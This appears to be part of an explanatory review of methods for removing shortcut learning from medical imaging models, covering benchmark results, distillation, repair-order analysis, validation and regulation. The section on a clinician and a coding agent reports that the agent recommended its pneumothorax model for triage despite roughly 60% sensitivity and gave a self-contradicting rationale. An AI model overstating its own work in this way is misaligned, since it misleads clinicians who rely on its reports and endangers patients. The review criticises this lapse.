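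The benchmark results fit this explanation. The table gives the X-ray results, including those from a reversed test in which sex matched the wrong diagnosis in 95% of films. In adversarial training, a classifier learns to predict the patient's sex from the network's internal numbers while the network learns to prevent it. The mutual-information method replaces D with another measure of dependence and uses an extra network to estimate it.

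| Method | AUROC, original test | AUROC, reversed test | Accuracy of predicting sex from z₁ (chance is 50%) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 6 min |
| Balancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 2 min |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% | 19 min |
| Adversarial training and balancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 61% | 8 min |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 14 min |
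| Distance correlation and balancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 3 min |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 52 min |

(For adversarial training, which doesn't divide the numbers into pairs, the fourth column refers to all of them.)

Balancing alone accounted for nearly all the improvement in diagnosis. Adding the distance-correlation penalty raised the reversed score from 0.84 to 0.85, a gain far smaller than the variation between training runs. The penalty also removed more information about sex, but a model can contain such information without relying on it.

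The penalty seems to have been more useful for retinal scans, where the confounder was a filter that the team had applied to the images. On the reversed test, balancing alone scored 0.90 and balancing with the penalty scored 0.98, although the results for balancing alone varied widely. Adding a penalty can also do harm. One based on maximum mean discrepancy lowered the balanced X-ray model's score on the reversed test from 0.84 to 0.77.

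An engineer could therefore reasonably balance the data first and add a penalty only if tests show that the model still relies on the confounder. Even balancing may be unnecessary when the correlation is weak. In a third task, with handwritten digits, no method helped much when the link between confounder and label was 85% or weaker.

Müller and Berens tested one known confounder at a time. In experiments with synthetic data, *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) found that penalties on a model's weights worked when the shortcut was correlated only with concepts that people had identified, but failed when it was correlated with unidentified concepts that were part of the real signal. One common penalty, L1, favours models that use few features. It increased reliance on the shortcut because a single shortcut could replace two unidentified concepts.

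### Learning from a small clean dataset

Labelling a confounder on every training image takes a lot of work. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) describes a method that reduces this work by having people prepare a small dataset without the shortcut. A "teacher" network trains on that dataset, and a "student" network then trains on the remaining data. Training penalizes the student when its predictions at several stages of the network differ from the teacher's.

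In one experiment on detecting pneumothorax, the team planted a small square that matched the diagnosis in 95% of the student's training films. They then compared sensitivity between patients for whom the square indicated the correct diagnosis and those for whom it didn't. With standard training, the difference was 0.91, so the network depended almost entirely on the square. Training with the teacher reduced the difference to 0.09. When the planted clue was faint noise over the whole film, the difference fell only from 0.94 to 0.37.

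Just Train Twice left differences of 0.95 for the square and 0.98 for the noise. That comparison may understate the method's performance, because Boland and colleagues used recommended settings without adjusting them to their data.

The teacher learned from 20% of the training data, which counted as clean because the team had not planted a shortcut in it. In a real project, an expert would have to decide which images are clean, and could do that only for known shortcuts. The images were ordinary CheXpert films, and earlier research had found the chest-drain shortcut in that collection. The teacher may have learned to use drains and passed that on to the student, and the experiment would not have revealed it.

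### A clinician and a coding agent

Clinicians who can identify a shortcut usually can't retrain a network. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* tested whether they could direct a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, to retrain one for them. The agent was based on Claude Opus 4.6.

A clinician asked for a model to detect pneumothorax and warned that it might rely on chest drains. The NIH training films had no drain labels, so the agent proposed training a drain detector on a smaller labelled collection, and the clinician approved. The agent used the detector's labels to balance the films by diagnosis and drain, and to train the network adversarially to make drains harder to recognise from its internal numbers. It also blended pairs of films and softened their labels, which discourages overconfident predictions. The agent could make up to 30 attempts of about half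 an hour each, without access to the test set, and kept a change only if it improved the main validation score.

| Measure | Without the drain correction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation with drains | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Share of false positives on films with a drain | 40% | 19% |
| Share of missed cases on films without a drain | 84% | 32% |
| AUROC without drains, SIIM-ACR collection | 0.817 | 0.861 |
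| AUROC without drains, VinDr-CXR collection | 0.873 | 0.963 |
| AUROC without drains, Nagoya hospital | 0.701 | 0.898 |

A partial correlation measures the link that remains between two things after accounting for a third, which here is presumably the true diagnosis. If drains had played no role, 16% of the false positives would have been on films with a drain, so 19% is close to ideal. The agent changed several things at once, so these results don't show which changes helped.

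The measurements also depend on the drain detector's unchecked labels. If the detector misses faint drains, some films labeled "without drains" actually have one. The same mistakes would affect both training and evaluation, so the evaluation might not reveal them.

At its default threshold, the corrected model had a sensitivity of about 60% and a specificity of 84%, so it would still miss about 40 of every 100 pneumothoraces. Its sensitivity was 68% for patients without a drain and 55% for those with one. The agent nevertheless recommended the model in its user guide as an aid to rapid triage. It wrote that the threshold favoured specificity because missing a pneumothorax is more harmful than a false alarm, but that is a reason to favour sensitivity. A doctor would probably notice this contradiction, which an automated check of the code would miss.

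Six clinicians tried the system through a website and answered a questionnaire. All six found communication efficient and agreed that the agent had understood their clinical goals. They were more cautious about using the resulting models on patients, and three said extensive external testing was needed, although the paper's abstract suggests that all six said so. The study did not compare the agent with an ordinary development team, and its findings are preliminary because it had so few participants.

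Researchers had described the drain shortcut in 2019, and the drain labels that the agent used already existed. The experiment therefore shows that an expert can use an agent to correct a known shortcut without writing code, but not that they would find an unknown one this way.

### Why one repair can expose another shortcut

A network may have several shortcuts, and removing one can make it more dependent on the others. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, works out when this happens in a simplified model. Each feature agrees with the correct label in a proportion p of the training examples, and the model gives it a weight of

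log(p / (1 − p)).

To classify a patient, the model adds the weights of the features that point to the right answer and subtracts the weights of those that point to the wrong one. It is correct if the total is above zero.

Suppose the signs in the lungs agree with the diagnosis in 95% of films (a weight of about 2.9), the presence or absence of a drain in 85% (about 1.7), and the choice of scanner in 96% (about 3.2). The table shows the totals for four patients, all with a pneumothorax and visible signs of it. The "usual" scanner is the one used for most pneumothorax patients in the training data.

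| Patient | Both shortcuts present | Drain shortcut removed | Scanner shortcut removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain, usual scanner | 7.8 | 6.1 | 4.6 |
| Drain, other scanner | 1.4 | −0.3 | 4.6 |
| No drain, usual scanner | 4.4 | 6.1 | 1.2 |
| No drain, other scanner | −2.0 | −0.3 | 1.2 |

At first, the model misdiagnoses only the patient who has no drain and was imaged on the other scanner. Removing the drain shortcut doesn't correct that mistake and creates a new one, because the second patient's drain had been offsetting the scanner's misleading effect. Removing only the scanner shortcut makes every diagnosis correct, since the signs in the lungs outweigh the drain. Engineers who can make only one repair should therefore start with the strongest shortcut, which isn't necessarily the one an expert noticed.

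Alavi proves that, in this model, removing a shortcut never lowers the accuracy of the worst group, though it can lower the accuracy of others. In simulations with 19,200 combinations of repairs, shortcuts and groups, 98.4% of the predicted losses occurred. That share fell to 35% when the engineers' edits reached only half of the training examples. The simulated model is simple, and its features are independent once the label is known, but Alavi also reports signs of the effect in deep networks trained on images.

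Engineers often remove shortcuts by editing the training images automatically, and the edits can go wrong. If a program erases a drain and accidentally erases the pneumothorax too, the film still has the label "pneumothorax", and the network learns to ignore the lungs. Alavi calculates the share of faulty edits that the simplified model can tolerate before it fails a group:

δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1).

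Here p is how often the real signs agree with the label, R is the total weight of the remaining shortcuts, and σ converts a weight back into a proportion. If the real signs agree in 95% of films and the only remaining shortcut agrees in 85%, the limit is (0.95 − 0.85) / 0.9, or about 11%. If the shortcut agrees in 90%, the limit is under 6%.

In an extreme simulation with no exceptions to the remaining shortcuts, one faulty edit among 1,000 examples reduced the worst group's accuracy to zero. Standard ways of preventing a model from fitting every example restored some tolerance for faulty edits. Alavi's procedure also includes checking a random sample of edits. This is a good use of a radiologist's time because an engineer may not notice that an edit has removed a faint pneumothorax.

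The usual tests would miss many of these problems. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), researchers typically evaluate a repair on data without the shortcut they removed. A good result shows that the model no longer needs that shortcut, but it may now rely on another shortcut that is still in the test data.

### Signing off on a model

Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, provide the most detailed recommendations for deciding whether a medical model is ready. Over three years, they consulted 92 experts in surgery, computer vision and data science about models that analyse surgical videos. The group agreed on 18 common mistakes and 124 recommendations. One mistake is overlooking spurious correlations, for example with a particular endoscope, surgical team or operating-room layout.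 Reinke and colleagues don't intend the recommendations as an exhaustive checklist, because not all of them suit every project, but a hospital can use them to decide what to demand.

A hospital should first ask for a record of the dataset. The record should contain the findings of the interview about the data's origin, including why the cases entered the dataset and what each label means. It should also list the experts and what they checked. If the team found a shortcut, the record should cover how they corrected it, which attempts failed and what they could not rule out.

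Many papers omit even basic information. Reinke and colleagues examined 46 papers on surgical AI from a leading 2023 conference and found that 59% did not fully report the size of their datasets. Only 47% stated that they had kept a test set untouched, and 37% left this unclear. In a simpler check of 89 papers from 2025, 74% left it unclear, though only one person rated these later papers.

After each repair, the engineers should repeat the held-out and external tests, the experiment that alters the named feature, and the subgroup comparison. They should also search again for other shortcuts. The final test needs patients whose results did not influence the choice of repair. Otherwise, the team may have chosen a repair that happened to suit the test patients.

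The average score is a poor basis for deciding whether a model is fit for use. Reinke and colleagues reanalysed programs that outline instruments in surgical videos. On an overlap scale from 0 to 1, the median program's score was 0.34 lower on images in which instruments crossed. Treating every video frame as an independent case also made the results look too certain. When the team accounted for many frames coming from the same operation, the confidence intervals became about twice as wide for outlining instruments and up to 13 times as wide for recognising surgical actions.

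The group recommends setting minimum requirements in advance and not deploying a model that misses any of them, however good its average performance is. For the pneumothorax model, a clinician might require a sensitivity of at least 80% in patients without a drain. The coding agent's model would fail because its sensitivity in those patients was 68%, even though its reliance on drains had almost disappeared.

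Such a condition is useful only if somebody can enforce it. The hospital should authorize a named clinician who is responsible for the affected patients to refuse the model. That clinician should not depend on its release for a publication or a bonus. An engineer should also be able to refuse it, for example after finding the same patients in both the training and test data.

If the hospital accepts the model, staff should use it only with the kinds of patients and equipment included in the tests. They can then monitor whether those conditions still hold by tracking the scanners, the X-ray projections and the share of patients with drains. The hospital should test the model again whenever it installs a new scanner or a new version of the software.

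They also need to check patients the model did not flag, because reviewing its alarms will never reveal a missed case. Suppose the model leaves 9,000 films unflagged in a month, and a radiologist rereads 200 of them at random and finds two missed pneumothoraces. The best estimate is 90 missed cases that month, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 320. The hospital would need to reread more films, or combine several months, to tell whether the model was getting worse.

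### What regulators require

In 2021, the medical-device regulators of the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom jointly published ten guiding principles, *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*. The first calls for multidisciplinary expertise throughout a product's life, including a thorough understanding of how the model will fit into clinical work. Others call for representative data and for monitoring after release. The principles do not by themselves bind manufacturers.

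Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets legal requirements for the data used to develop high-risk systems. Providers must track where the data came from and how they were collected, labelled and cleaned. They must state their assumptions about what the data measure, look for biases that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and take steps to correct them. The data must also suit the place and circumstances in which the system will operate. A provider whose model relies on which hospital the data came from could violate several of these requirements. But Article 10 does not require anyone with subject knowledge to examine the data, so a provider could assign the whole task to engineers.

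The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Those products included medical devices when the Act was passed.
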